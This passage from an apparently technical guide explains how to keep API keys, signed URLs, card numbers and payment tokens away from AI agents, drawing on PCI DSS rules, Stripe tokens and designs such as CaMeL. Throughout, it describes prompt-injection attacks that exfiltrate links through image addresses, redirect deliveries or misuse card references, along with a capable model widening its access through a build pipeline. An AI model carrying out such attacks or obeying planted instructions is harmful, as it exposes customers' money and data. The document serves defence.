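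Sweeney also describes a flaw in token exchange that affects agents passing work to one another. A compromised program in the middle can submit two tokens from unrelated delegations and receive a properly signed token recording a delegation that never took place. He proposes a signed receipt for each step. His draft, like Hartman's, is an individual proposal.

### Should the sandbox hold a working token at all?

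Anthropic's engineers concluded in April 2026 that narrow permissions shouldn't be relied on to make an agent's tokens safe, because they depend on a guess about what Claude can't do with them. They add that an attacker who obtains the tokens can start new, unrestricted sessions and assign them work.

The payment company enforces a token's scope, so even a more capable model can't use a read-only token to send a refund. But a more capable model can find ways to do more harm within the scope. For example, a token may permit changes to only one code repository, but that repository may contain the instructions for an automatic build that runs with the password for the shop's website. A model capable enough to find this route can edit the instructions and gain access to the website.

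However, the model could make the same edit through a proxy. Keeping the token out of the sandbox stops a thief from using it elsewhere, after the session ends, or without the proxy's rules and logs, but it doesn't reduce what the agent can do during the session. Anthropic's argument is a good reason not to rely on narrow scope alone, but the shop should still request the narrowest scope it needs.

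How much a short lifetime helps depends on how soon a thief uses the token. A short-lived token found in last week's logs is useless because it has expired. But if a prompt injection sends the token straight to an attacker's program, the program can use it immediately. At 20 requests a second, it could copy 1,200 order records in one minute and 18,000 in 15 minutes, which might be every order the shop has had.

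Each approach has its costs:

- **Short-lived tokens** work only with services that issue them, and their permissions can be only as narrow as the service allows. The broker still needs a store of long-lived credentials with which to obtain them.
- **A proxy** adds a hop to every request, and an operator has to configure it for each service. If it fails, the agents that depend on it lose access immediately.

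Issuing credentials also takes administrative work. In *Workload Authorization Grant*, Carleton (2026) observes that the person who creates an agent usually isn't authorised to issue its credentials, so companies end up giving all their agents the same one. He proposes that the platform hosting the agents vouch for each one with a signed statement, which the agent exchanges for a short-lived access token. Carleton works for Anthropic, but his early draft doesn't represent the company's position.

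The two approaches can also be combined. A proxy can insert a short-lived token as easily as a permanent key, and a token stolen from the proxy would soon expire. The shop should use a proxy for the courier, whose API key is permanent. For the photo uploads, it can put temporary Amazon keys in the sandbox and limit them to one folder.

Short-lived credentials can also help with databases. Amazon's hosted PostgreSQL can accept a token that lasts 15 minutes in place of a password. The database checks the token only at login, so an open connection can continue after the token expires.

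### Why a signed URL is a credential

A model can easily end up handling a signed URL, because it looks like any other link. If the customer asks for the invoice for order 4417, a tool might return this:

```
files.shop.example/invoices/4417.pdf?expires=1796472000&signature=9c1f...7be2
```

The number after `expires` is noon on 5 December 2026 in Universal Time, written as a count of seconds since the start of 1970. The program that makes the link computes the signature from a secret key:

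signature = HMAC(key, method, path, expiry and other signed fields)

The method is the type of request, here a download, and the path identifies the file. When someone opens the link, the storage service checks the signature by repeating the calculation, as AWS does for signed requests. Some services, including Google's, can instead check a signature made with a private key, but the link works the same way.

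If the customer changes 4417 to 4418 or moves the expiry to next year, the signature no longer matches. She can't compute a new one without the key, and she can't work out the key from the signature.

Seeing the link doesn't reveal the signing key, but anyone who has the link can use it to get the invoice. The service checks the request's method, path, time and signature, but not who sent it, so a stolen copy of the link passes.

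Expiry limits the damage, but AWS and Google Cloud both let links last as long as seven days. An AWS link made with temporary credentials also stops working when those credentials expire, so a program with a 15-minute key can't create a link that lasts all week. Microsoft's Azure has a seven-day limit for links that a program signs on behalf of a logged-in identity, but a link signed with the storage account's own key can last for years.

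A single link is usually difficult to cancel before it expires. The shop can delete or move the file, or it can withdraw the signing key, which breaks every other link made with that key.

### Giving the model a file identifier instead

A signed URL in the context ends up in the same places as any other secret there. The model also has to copy a long signature exactly, and one wrong character breaks the link.

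Prompt injection is a more serious problem. A planted instruction could make the model display an image from an attacker's website and include the invoice link in the image's address. If the chat window loads images automatically, the customer's browser sends the link to the attacker.

The model doesn't need the link to deliver an invoice. It can work with an identifier while the shop's application handles the file:

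1. The customer, signed in to account 208, asks for her invoice.
2. The model calls `get_invoice` with the order number 4417.
3. The tool takes the account number from her session, checks that the order is hers, and returns the identifier `inv_4417`.
4. The model writes a reply that includes the identifier, and the chat window turns it into a download button.
5. The customer clicks the button. The shop's server reads her session and checks again that the invoice belongs to her.
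6. The server creates a signed URL that lasts 60 seconds and redirects her browser to it. Alternatively, the server reads the file from storage and streams it to her.

The identifier doesn't have to be hard to guess, because it gives no access by itself. Someone who tries `inv_4418` still has to pass the check in step 5.

With streaming, no signed URL leaves the server, but the server has to transfer the whole file itself. For invoices, this adds almost no load. For large videos, a short-lived link is probably the better choice.

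When a customer writes by email, the assistant can reply with a link to the shop's invoice page, where she signs in before downloading the file. If she forwards the email, the recipient sees a login page.

This also protects the invoice from software that opens or records links. Web servers commonly log the full address of each request, including the signature, and browsers keep it in their history. Messaging apps fetch links to build previews, and email filters open them to check for malware. Any of these could get a working copy of a signed URL sent in a message.

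A single-use signed URL in an email can fail because the email filter may use it up before the customer clicks. If the server creates the signed URL only after the customer clicks, the message contains no signed URL for the filter to fetch. The customer's browser and the storage service may still record the URL, but it stops working a minute later.

### When another tool needs the link

Some tools accept a file only as a web address. The bookkeeping company's MCP server might have a tool called `import_document` with one argument, `url`, which the model has to fill in.

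The model can write `inv_4417` there. Before the harness sends the call, it checks that this tool may receive invoices and that the current user may share this one. It then replaces the identifier with a newly signed link. The link reaches the bookkeeper without entering the context, provided the harness also removes it from any reply that repeats it.

Some hosted agent services contact the MCP server themselves, so the shop can't make this replacement and the link has to pass through the model. The shop should limit the link to downloading one file and have it expire after a few minutes. Azure and AWS can also restrict a link to particular network addresses, so the shop could make it work only from the bookkeeper's servers and not from a thief's own computer.

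The expiry still has to leave enough time for the job. If the bookkeeper puts imports in a queue and fetches the file ten minutes later, a five-minute link will fail. The shop can time a few imports before choosing a limit.

If the bookkeeper has to return a corrected invoice, it may need an upload link. The shop should make that link for a new, empty location. A thief who obtained an upload link to the original file could replace the invoice with one that shows his own bank details.

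## Masked values and tokenised references

An identifier such as `inv_4417` is enough for an invoice because the model only has to hand the file over. However, the model often has to discuss a payment card with its owner. It can do that with a masked description of the card and a reference, which is a name that points to a stored value.

Suppose the customer in account 208 paid for order 4417, saw an error message, and paid again with her other saved card. Both payments went through, and she wants one refunded.

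1. The model calls `list_payments` with the order number.
2. The tool takes her account number from the session, finds both payments, and gives each card a name for this conversation. It returns "card_1, Visa ending 4242, £48" and "card_2, Mastercard ending 4444, £48".
3. The model asks which card she wants the refund on, and she answers "the Visa".
4. The model calls `refund_payment` with `card_1`.
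5. The tool looks up `card_1` in a table that the shop's server keeps for this session. It checks that the card belongs to account 208 and paid for this order, then asks the payment company for the refund.
6. The tool returns "£48 refunded to Visa ending 4242", and the model tells the customer.

The model uses the masked description to match "the Visa" to the right reference. Nobody could buy anything with either.

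The tool has to mask the card number before returning it. If the tool returned the full number and only the chat window masked it, the customer would see "ending 4242", but the full number would already be in the model's context.

### What to check before resolving a reference

Resolving a reference means replacing it with the value it points to. A name such as `card_2`, like `inv_4417`, is easy to guess and gives no access by itself. Before resolving a reference, the tool needs to check who is asking, in which session, for what purpose, and where the value will go.

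| Check | An attempt that fails |
|---|---|
| User | A man signed in to account 311 asks for a refund to `card_2`. The tool searches only his own cards. |
| Session | Someone copies `card_2` from last week's transcript. The name stopped working when that conversation ended. |
| Purpose | A planted instruction tells the model to buy a gift voucher with `card_2`. The server issued the name for refunds only. |
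| Destination | A planted instruction tells the model to email `card_2` to a stranger. The email tool can't resolve card references, so the stranger gets the text "card_2". |

A planted instruction could still make the model refund `card_2` when the customer chose `card_1`, and that request would pass every check. The harm is small, because the money goes back to the same customer and the tool can refuse a second refund.

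The open-source library mcp-pvp follows similar rules. Ready Tensor's *Securing AI Agent Pipelines*, an article by the library's developers, describes a local vault for each session. The library resolves a reference only when a tool runs, and only if a policy explicitly allows it. Anthropic has described a related design for MCP, which mbgsec's *Code execution with MCP* (2025) quotes. Client software replaces customers' email addresses and phone numbers with substitutes before the model reads a spreadsheet, and restores the real ones when the model sends the rows to a sales database. The operator can also set fixed rules for where the data may go.

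### Five kinds of substitute

`card_1` and "Visa ending 4242" are two of several ways to stand in for a card number.

- Masking shows part of the value and hides the rest.
- A random vault token is a random string that the vault stores in a table beside the real value. Here, the vault makes a new one each time it stores a value.
- A repeatable token is the same every time for the same value. The vault can reuse its earlier table entry, or compute the token with HMAC and a secret key.
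- Format-preserving encryption turns a 16-digit number into another 16-digit number, and anyone with the key can reverse it.
- A session-only name, such as `card_1`, has a meaning only within one conversation.

| Substitute | What the model can do with it | What it reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Masked value | Show it to the owner; tell most cards apart | The visible digits |
| Random vault token | Pass it to a tool | Almost nothing |
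| Repeatable token | Match, count and join records | Which records share a value, and how often it occurs |
| Format-preserving encryption | Pass it through software that expects 16 digits; match records if the key and settings stay the same | The length and format, and often which records share a value |
| Session-only name | Refer to the value during the conversation | How many values there are, and perhaps their order |

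Joining records means linking those that contain the same value, such as a refund and a purchase made with one card. If the shop's manager asks which cards have had more than three refunds this month, the model needs repeatable tokens, so that the same card always gets the same token. If each refund got a new random token, every refund would seem to involve a different card.

Because the same value always gets the same token, someone who knows that a customer made 37 purchases in March can look for the token that occurs 37 times that month, then follow that customer's other purchases. Anyone who can request these repeatable tokens from the vault can also submit possible card numbers until one returns a token they have already seen. The model should therefore have no tool that turns a number of its choice into a token.

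Session-only names avoid most of this because they change with each conversation. *CuratorKIT* (2026), a toolkit for preparing training data, applies the same idea to fake names. It gives each person one fake name throughout a sample, then discards the mapping so that nobody can link that person across samples.

Format-preserving encryption is mainly useful for old software that rejects anything except 16 digits. A language model has no such restriction, and a filter may flag a substitute that looks like a card number, or a member of staff may try to charge it.

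The US standards agency NIST has also become more cautious about this kind of encryption. Its *Recommendation for Block Cipher Modes of Operation* (Dworkin, 2016) specified two methods, FF1 and FF3. A draft revision (Dworkin and Mouha, 2025) drops FF3 and requires a larger set of possible values for FF1. Small sets are risky because an attacker who collects enough examples can list most of the pairs of original and encrypted values. Comments on the draft closed in April 2025, and no final version seems to have appeared. The 2016 text still includes FF3, but new systems should not use it.

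### How much a masked card number gives away

A 16-digit card number with its first six and last four digits visible has six hidden digits, so 1,000,000 numbers would fit. The Luhn check rules out nine in ten of them, leaving 100,000. Its doubling step turns the ten possible digits into ten different results, so whatever the other five hidden digits are, exactly one value of the sixth makes the total a multiple of 10.

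| What is visible | Hidden digits | Possible numbers | After the Luhn check |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Visa" (which means the first digit is 4) and the last four | 11 | 10¹¹ | 10¹⁰ |
| First six and last four | 6 | 10⁶ | 10⁵ |
| First eight and last four | 4 | 10⁴ | 10³ |

The first six or eight digits of a card number are the bank identification number (BIN), which identifies the card's issuer. Under PCI DSS, the card industry's security standard, a screen may show at most the BIN and the last four digits unless the business has documented a reason to show more, according to PCI SSC's *How can an entity meet PCI DSS requirements for PAN masking*. The format in the last row of the table is therefore allowed for a card with an eight-digit BIN. The support assistant doesn't need the BIN, so the shop should send it only the brand and the last four digits.

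Truncation, unlike masking, permanently removes the middle digits from a stored number. PCI SSC's *What are acceptable formats for truncation of primary account numbers?* gives the first six and last four digits as the starting point for what a business may keep. It warns that two different truncations of the same card make the number much easier to rebuild. SecureTrust's *Migration to Eight Digit Bank Identification Numbers* says the rules for some cards let a business keep the first six and any other four. If one of the shop's logs keeps the first six and last four digits, and another keeps the first six and the ninth to twelfth, someone with both logs is missing only two of the 16 digits, and the Luhn check leaves just ten possible numbers.

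#### Why an unkeyed hash undoes the masking

A developer might add a hash to the masked number so that the model can match records that involve the same card. Anyone can compute an unkeyed hash such as the common SHA-256. A thief who sees the first six digits, the last four and the hash can therefore hash all 100,000 possible numbers and find the card number that matches.

The security firm CyberCX estimates that a 64-core computer can recover about 1,000 card numbers a second this way, or 10 million in three hours. If each takes up to 100,000 guesses, the computer tests up to 100 million numbers a second. At that speed, even showing "Visa ending 4242" alongside an unkeyed hash of the card number would be unsafe, because the computer could try all 10 billion possibilities in under two minutes.

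Adding a random string, called a salt, before hashing doesn't help if a thief can read the salt too. A secret key helps because the thief can't test a guess without it. PCI DSS now requires a keyed hash of the entire number wherever a business relies on hashing to make stored card numbers unreadable. The rule covers hashes made after 31 March 2025 but not older ones, as PCI SSC's *Do PCI DSS requirements for keyed cryptographic hashing apply to previously hashed* (2023) explains.

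A business that stores both hashed and truncated versions of a number must also prevent anyone from linking them. The simplest solution is not to keep both, according to PCI SSC's *How can an entity ensure that hashed and truncated versions cannot be* (2025). The shop's assistant doesn't need a hash, since a tool can compare the cards.

### When the model gets a reference wrong

Developers often refer to stored records by UUIDs, random 36-character identifiers that models handle poorly. Anthropic's *Writing effective tools for agents* reports that replacing random identifiers with meaningful names, or even with numbers counting from zero, made Claude significantly more precise at retrieval tasks. Bhayani (2026), in *Using Plain Integers in MCP Tool Parameters Cuts Agent Errors*, says models write plausible UUIDs that don't exist because they are matching the pattern of a UUID.

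Bhayani's explanation suggests a drawback to short names. A miscopied UUID almost certainly matches nothing, so the tool returns an error and no money moves. But if the model writes `card_2` instead of `card_1`, it has named a real card. The shop can catch many such slips by making `refund_payment` require the card's last four digits too and reject the call if they don't match the reference.

Software can also prevent a model from inventing references. Costa, Köpf and colleagues point out in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) that when the model is writing an argument, the program generating its output can allow only names that exist at that moment. In *SPA* (2026), a design for agents that keep data between requests, the model has to write a reference as a separate object, such as `{"var": "card_1"}`. The harness can then distinguish a reference from a customer's message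 that contains "card_1".

This works less neatly in ordinary prose, where a model may have to write a letter around labels such as `[PERSON_1]`. *Reversible Pseudonymisation of Documents Sent to External LLMs* (Beskorovainyi, 2026) tested how well such labels survive. Beskorovainyi's software replaced personal details in invented documents with labels, two small models each wrote a summary of and a reply to every document, and the software then restored the details.

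In 760 answers in British English, the software restored all but one of the labels it had issued. One of the models had altered 63 labels, but the software accepts small changes, such as a missing bracket, and recovered them all. Another tool that Beskorovainyi tested, pii-guard, required labels to match exactly and lost nearly every altered one. This is a good reason to write a parser that accepts small changes, though for a refund I would rather the tool rejected a damaged reference than guessed.

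The models also made up labels. In the English answers, one made up 21 and the other none. A made-up label has no original value to restore, so a customer would see `[ORG_2]` in her letter. In Russian, the software correctly restored only about 95% of the labels for names. Most of the failures happened because the software put surnames into the wrong grammatical form. Beskorovainyi tested his own software on documents from the generator he had used to develop it, so results on real letters could be worse.

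A model can also mistake a substitute for real data. A coding agent that finds a dummy string where it expects an API key may decide that the key is broken and ask the user to paste in the real one. A developer can add a sentence to the system prompt explaining that other software fills in the real value.

### What substitution does to accuracy

Deußer, Hahnbück and colleagues (2026), in *On the Impact of Anonymization on the Performance of Large Language Models*, ran five models on 11 benchmarks, with and without masking identifying details. They replaced each detected name, place or other such detail with a numbered label, so every "London" in a text became `<LOC>-1`. They put the originals back into the answers before scoring.

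Most scores fell by a few points. The average drop was 6.9 percentage points for Qwen2.5-72B, one of the two strongest models, and 2.3 for Teuken-7B, the weakest. The worst result was on RGB, a test of finding and combining facts from retrieved documents, where GPT-4o mini's score fell from 0.80 to 0.32. On a test of long reasoning problems, such as mysteries, the same model scored 0.70 with numbered labels but 0.52 when every detail was replaced with the same "redacted" mark, which made suspects indistinguishable. Telling the model that its input had been anonymised made no real difference.

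The paper's examples explain much of the loss. The software had replaced "Earth" and "Sun" in a question about eclipses, and the model chose the wrong answer. In another question, the euro rose from $1.36 to $1.40, but the software had replaced both prices with labels, and the model concluded that the euro had fallen. No reader could have worked out the direction from the labels. The hidden details mattered to the task and weren't private.

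I therefore expect a much smaller loss from hiding credentials and card numbers, whose characters rarely affect the answer. The models were also old when the paper appeared. Still, Deußer and colleagues give the shop a reason to replace only what it needs to hide, because an assistant that reads `<MONETARYVALUE>-1` instead of £48 can't judge whether a refund is fair.

Realistic fake values are an alternative to labels. *SurrogateShield* (2026) reports that they retained 94.85% of "semantic utility" over 1,123 queries, compared with 81.59% for placeholder redaction. That measure compares the meaning of texts and doesn't show whether a model completed a task correctly. *Locale-Conditioned Few-Shot Prompting Mitigates Demonstration Regurgitation in On-Device PII Substitution* (2026) explains that fake values also have to be of the right type, and consistent so that one person doesn't appear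 to be several people.

Realistic fake values make it hard to notice when the software fails to restore the originals. Anyone reading a letter would spot a leftover `[PERSON_1]`, but a leftover fake name like "Marcus Chen" looks real, so the customer gets a letter addressed to someone else. For card numbers, "card_1, Visa ending 4242" is clearer and safer than a fake number.

### Letting ordinary code move the contents

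References can also stand for whole emails, files and search results. Simon Willison's *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (2023) proposed an assistant with two models and a controller, which is ordinary software. The privileged model takes the user's request and can call tools, but never reads untrusted content. The quarantined model reads that content and has no tools.

To summarise an email, the privileged model requests the latest message, and the controller stores it as `$VAR1`. The privileged model then requests a summary of `$VAR1`. The controller sends the email to the quarantined model, stores the summary as `$VAR2`, and reports only that the job is done. The privileged model then outputs "Your latest email, summarized: $VAR2", and the controller replaces `$VAR2` with the summary on the user's screen.

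Willison called his own solution "pretty bad" because it would be complicated to build and less pleasant to use. In *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind described a gap in the solution that he had missed and proposed a system called CaMeL to close it.

The gap is easiest to see with the shop. A customer emails to say that her parcel should go to a new address, and the privileged model writes this plan:

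```python
email = get_email("latest")
address = ask_quarantined_model("Find the new address", email)
change_delivery(order="4417", address=address)
```

The model has used only variable names, so nothing in the email can change the plan. But if a stranger wrote the email, or added a line to it, `address` will contain the stranger's address. The plan then runs as written and sends the parcel to the stranger.

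CaMeL runs such plans in its own interpreter for a restricted form of Python. The interpreter records where each value came from, including that `address` came from an email (Willison, 2025, *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*). Before it calls `change_delivery`, it applies a rule, which might allow only addresses already on the customer's account and refer any others to a member of staff.

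This arrangement also keeps unexpected secrets from the privileged model. If somebody has typed the password for the courier's website into an order's notes, the privileged model sees only a variable called `notes`. The quarantined model reads the password and could repeat it in its answer, so the rules about where that answer can go still matter. The quarantined model can be small enough to run on the user's computer, which would keep the notes away from the company that runs the larger model.

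#### Results and later versions

Most tests of these designs use AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, banking and travel tasks with planted instructions. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) reports that CaMeL completed 67% of the tasks, and *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks.

Costa and colleagues built a similar system called FIDES, which hides a tool result only when reading it would restrict what the agent may do next. FIDES stopped every attack in AgentDojo when it had suitable rules, but some attacks still worked with the rules switched off, so hiding the contents behind variable names isn't enough by itself. FIDES also lowered task completion by 6.3% compared with a basic agent.

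Variable names suit tasks that need the same tool calls whatever the data contains, such as forwarding the latest invoice to the accountant. A model can plan these calls without reading the data. For "Complete the tasks due today in my to-do list", the next step depends on what the list contains, so some model has to read it. The designer can only choose which model reads the list and limit what that model passes back.

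Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, studied agents that give work to other agents. Even when each agent ran CaMeL, an attack could cross from one to the next. The first agent put text from a website into the sentence it sent to the second, and the second treated the whole sentence as a trusted instruction. They fixed this by sending the instruction and the variables separately, so that the second agent's planner never read the website's text.

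| Setup | Average attack success over five models |
|---|---|
| No CaMeL | 12.9% |
| CaMeL in each agent | 0.2% |
| CaMeL with separate variables | 0.0% |

The 12.9% comes mostly from two older models, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. GPT-5.5 resisted all 949 attempts without any protection, though Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that attacks designed to adapt to the model could do better. The protected agents completed fewer ordinary tasks, mainly because they planned in advance and couldn't add a step when a result required one, but the drop was smallest for the strongest models.

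CaMeL applies its rules while the plan is running, so it may find a forbidden step only after several others have finished. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) checks the plan before any tool runs. It turns the plan into a map of every path the plan could take, then checks the map against rules such as "never send money to a recipient taken from untrusted data". If a path breaks a rule, it describes that path to the model, which tries to write a better plan. Because the map simplifies loops, the check sometimes rejects a safe plan.

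For the shop's refunds, `get_order` and `refund_payment` already provide most of this protection with far less software. Variable passing is worthwhile when an assistant has many tools and reads a lot of text from strangers.

### When the characters seem to matter

A tool can do most of the jobs that appear to require the secret itself, but care is needed over what it reveals.

#### Checking a key's format

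If the courier's API key stops working, the model can call `check_key("courier_key")`. Ordinary code compares the stored key with the courier's published format and returns something like "41 characters, expected 40; ends with a space". The model can then suggest removing the space.

The developer should write the checks in advance, because a tool that answered any yes-or-no question about the key would gradually reveal it. Six answers are enough to identify one character out of 64, so about 240 would reveal a 40-character key. Tallam and Miller describe similar leaks in CaMeL, where the number of times a loop runs, or whether an error occurs, can reveal a hidden value.

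A key in an undocumented format is harder to handle, because nobody can write checks for it. If the courier can issue a test key, the shop can let the model read that key and revoke it afterwards.

#### Comparing two keys

Suppose the website can book couriers but the assistant can't, and the manager suspects they use different keys. A tool can take the names of the two stored keys and return "same" or "different". If the keys are on separate machines, a program on each machine can use a shared secret to compute an HMAC of its key, and the tool can compare the results.

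The tool should accept only references, not values that the model types in. Otherwise, a planted instruction could make the model try the 100,000 possible numbers for a partly masked card, although guessing a 40-character random key would be impractical.

#### Writing a configuration file

The model can write the whole file with a name where the key belongs:

```
courier_url = https://api.courier.example
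courier_key = ${COURIER_API_KEY}
```

When the shop installs the program, its deployment software fills in the key on a server that the model can't access. If the program then fails to start, a tool can show the model the finished file with the key masked.

This doesn't work if the agent has to run the program in its own sandbox, because code there could read the finished file. In that case, the shop can use a short-lived test key or, if the courier's service is compatible, a placeholder that a network proxy replaces.

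#### Reading out a one-time code

A supplier's website might send a six-digit code to the shop's phone or inbox when the assistant logs in. The model doesn't need to read the code, because a tool can find it in the message and enter it only on that supplier's login page.

If a staff member wants to see the code, the model can write "Your code is `{{code_1}}`" and the chat window can fill in the digits, as in Willison's design. A voice assistant can do the same if a separate program turns the model's text into speech. But a model that produces speech directly can't pronounce digits that aren't in its context, so the application would have to play the code as a separate recording or show it on a screen.

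Ordinary software may also fail to find the login code, for example when it arrives as a picture or in an unusually worded email. A model then has to read the message. A quarantined model with no tools is the safest choice, and ordinary software can check that its answer is exactly six digits before passing it to the login page.

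## Card payments and web forms

Unlike the shop's other secrets, card details are subject to the card industry's own security standard, PCI DSS. It covers systems that store, process or transmit card details, with no exception for language models.

### What the rules cover

The standard protects "account data", which consists of cardholder data and sensitive authentication data, according to the PCI Security Standards Council's *For PCI DSS, can sensitive account data be stored before authorization?* Banks use sensitive authentication data to check that the card and the person paying are genuine. Authorisation is the bank's approval of a payment.

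| Card detail | Kind of data | Can a business keep it after authorisation? |
|---|---|---|
| Full number (PAN) | Cardholder data | Yes, if it protects the number |
| Name and expiry date | Cardholder data | Yes, with protection if it keeps them with the number |
| Security code | Sensitive authentication data | No, even encrypted |
| PIN | Sensitive authentication data | No, even encrypted |

The PCI Security Standards Council's *Can unencrypted PANs be sent over e-mail, instant messaging, SMS, or chat?* prohibits sending unprotected card numbers by chat, even inside a company. A business may ask for card numbers by chat, but it must then protect the channel under every applicable requirement of the PCI Data Security Standard. The systems behind the channel also come under the standard, as the council's *Are entities allowed to request that cardholder data be provided* (2025) explains. If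 a customer types her card number into a chat with a shop's assistant, those systems would include the harness, its logs and monitoring tools, and probably the model provider's servers.

According to WithPCI, which publishes an unofficial copy of the rules, a shop that receives a card number it didn't ask for can either secure the channel to this standard or delete the number and take steps to prevent a repeat. Deleting it is much less work for a small shop. A filter on the chat box can then catch most later card numbers before the model reads them.

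The security code is harder to handle because a harness keeps whole conversations. The PCI Security Standards Council's *Can card verification codes be stored for card-on-file or recurring transactions?* allows a business to collect the code for a particular purchase but requires it to delete the code completely once the bank has authorised the payment, even if the customer has given permission to keep it. If a customer typed the code into the chat, the shop would have to delete it from the conversation, the logs and anywhere else it had been copied as soon as the payment was authorised.

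The ban on storing security codes also covers concierge services, which keep a customer's card details to book restaurants or buy theatre tickets for her later. A company that runs a shopping agent offers much the same service, so it can't store her code either. The company can still charge her saved card, because those payments don't require the code.

Banks treat a card's security code as a sign that the cardholder is making the purchase. If a business stored the code beside a payment token, it could send both with every later payment, and the bank would wrongly believe that the cardholder had just typed the code. A code is dangerous even if it is stolen without the card number. In an example from the PCI Security Standards Council's *why is storage of sensitive authentication data (SAD) after authorization not permitted*, criminals steal codes from one seller and card numbers from another,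 then match them by customers' email addresses.

PCI DSS sets no time limit on holding the card verification code before authorisation, but some card brands forbid storing it even then. If an assistant has to wait for somebody to approve a purchase, it should collect the code only after they approve.

#### The Council's AI principles

In September 2025, the PCI Security Standards Council published principles for using AI in payment systems. The principles are guidance, but AI systems must still meet any of the Council's standards that already apply to them.

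The Council's first warning to businesses is not to trust AI systems with "high-impact secrets or unprotected sensitive data", such as cryptographic keys, unsecured account data, and access tokens that aren't specific to the AI system. This leaves room for an agent to have its own credential. The Council recommends that such credentials have narrow permissions, be revocable, and be technically tied to the system that uses them, so that a thief can't use a copy.

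When an agent needs payment data, the Council suggests payment tokens or single-use card numbers, with limits on the amount, the number of payments, the seller and the lifetime. If the agent doesn't need the full card number, a truncated one may be enough.

The Council also recommends logging enough detail, where possible, to audit the prompts and the model's reasoning. Such a log would contain any card number in a prompt, so following this advice safely depends on keeping card numbers out of prompts.

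### Buying a $60 part with a payment token

The shop's label printer breaks, and the assistant finds a replacement part for $60 from a seller that takes payments through Stripe. Stripe has a substitute for a card called a Shared Payment Token, which works for one seller, up to a maximum amount and until a set time. Stripe's *Process payment credentials from an agent* describes the payment from the seller's side. With the shop's own tools added, the purchase could go like this:

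1. Mia enters the shop's card in a payment form outside the chat. Stripe stores the card and gives the shop's server an identifier for it. The model sees only "parts card, Visa ending 4242".
2. The model calls `buy_part` with the seller, the part and "parts card". The tool gets the total from the seller's checkout and asks Mia to approve $60.
3. The shop's server asks Stripe for a token. It sends the card's identifier, the seller's identifier, a maximum of 6,000 cents and an expiry time one hour away.
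4. Stripe returns the token, and the server sends it to the seller.
5. The seller asks Stripe to charge $60. Stripe checks the token's limits and charges the card behind it.
6. Stripe notifies the shop and the seller that the seller has used the token. The tool returns "$60 paid, Visa ending 4242" to the model.

The token travels between the servers of the shop, Stripe and the seller, so it doesn't have to enter the model's context. The seller never gets the card number, but it can see the card's brand, last four digits and expiry date, as the sample in Stripe's *The Shared Payment Granted Token object* shows.

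If the seller runs out of parts after step 4, the shop can revoke the token, and Stripe tells both sides that it no longer works. Several other things could go wrong:

| Event | Result |
|---|---|
| Somebody copies the token from a log | They can't charge it without access to the seller's Stripe account |
| Another seller presents the token | The payment fails, because Stripe granted the token to the first seller's account |
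| The price rises to $75 | The $75 charge fails, and the shop needs a new token |
| The seller tries to charge it the next day | The payment fails, because the token has expired |

A Shared Payment Token is much safer to lose than a card number. Almost anyone can use a card number and its security code, but Stripe accepts the token only in a request that carries the right seller's API key. A dishonest seller could still charge the full $60 and send nothing.

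The maximum amount limits the seller but not the shop's own software. Stripe's *Create a SharedPaymentIssuedToken* lists the values needed to create a token, and a customer's approval isn't among them. The shop's server could replace the $60 token with one for $75 or $7,500 without asking Mia. If the model fills in the maximum, a planted instruction could cause it to enter a higher one. The tool should take the maximum from the total Mia approved and ask her again when the price changes.

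The shop should also set the expiry itself. Stripe lists it as optional, and the sample token in Stripe's *The Shared Payment Issued Token object* lasts exactly 24 hours. An hour is enough for a seller that charges immediately, but one that charges only when it ships the part may need longer.

### The "agent" that collects the card details

In Stripe's instructions, "agent" means the business that runs the AI agent, including its servers and forms. The first step is for the agent to collect payment details from the buyer. A developer who takes "agent" to mean the model could have it ask for the card number in the chat. In the printer example, the shop runs its own assistant, so it is both the agent and the buyer.

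A Shared Payment Token protects card details from the seller, but the agent's business may handle them in full before the token exists. In Stripe's guide to card payments under the Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), a standard for purchases by agents, the buyer enters her card details and the agent's server sends Stripe the full number, the expiry date and, if collected, the security code. Stripe then returns a token. Stripe tells developers to collect the details through a form that complies with PCI DSS and to keep the agent's secret API key on the server.

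A safe version has a tool called `request_card` with no arguments. When the model calls it, the harness opens a payment form, and the tool returns something like "Mastercard ending 4444 saved as card_2". An unsafe version has a tool called `save_card` with arguments for the number, expiry date and security code. The model would need all three in its context to fill them in, so any later attempt to protect the card would come after the details had leaked.

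The shop can also keep card details off its own servers. *Agentic Commerce Protocol Integration*, a guide from the card-storage company Basis Theory, uses the company's form fields, which developers put on their own pages. The buyer's browser sends the card number to Basis Theory, and the developer's software gets a substitute. Apple Pay and Google Pay supply a payment token, so the agent's server doesn't handle the card number either.

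### Single-use cards

Many sellers accept only a card number typed into a form. A single-use card works in these forms because it provides a valid card number for one purchase.

Link, Stripe's digital wallet, has a version for agents. Hill's *Giving agents the ability to pay* explains that a customer connects her wallet to an agent through OAuth, and the agent then asks her to approve each purchase. After she approves, Link gives the agent a single-use card or a Shared Payment Token, and her real card stays in the wallet. Approving each purchase was the only option at launch, but she can now also approve a budget and let the agent spend within it, according to Link's *Give your agent a wallet you control*. Only customers in the United States and Canada can pay with the wallet, but the seller can be elsewhere.

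The card number can still end up in the model's context. The agent gets the card by running a command, and Stripe's *Enable agents to spend* warns that one form of this command prints the full number, security code and billing address, which model transcripts and logs can capture. Stripe recommends the `--output-file` option, which writes these details to a file and prints only the brand, last four digits, expiry date and file location. Vellum describes the same arrangement in its AI assistant, where the checkout reads the card from a file.

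Only the user account that created the file holding the card number can read it. But the model's commands often run under that account, in which case a command can print the number. The number also has to be entered into the seller's form, and if the model does this with an ordinary typing tool, it has to read the number first. A separate program should fetch the number and fill in the form, preferably outside the sandbox.

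The access token for the wallet needs protection too. According to Stripe's *Link Agent Wallet*, Link's software reads this token from an environment variable, which code in a sandbox can print. A thief who obtained the token could request purchases, but the customer would normally have to approve them. If she had also let the agent analyse her finances, the thief could read her bank transactions without further approval.

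#### If the price changes

When the part's price rises to $75, the agent can ask Link to raise the limit. The customer has to approve the new total. If the increase fails, the agent has to start a new request. Link can't raise the limit once the agent has used the card.

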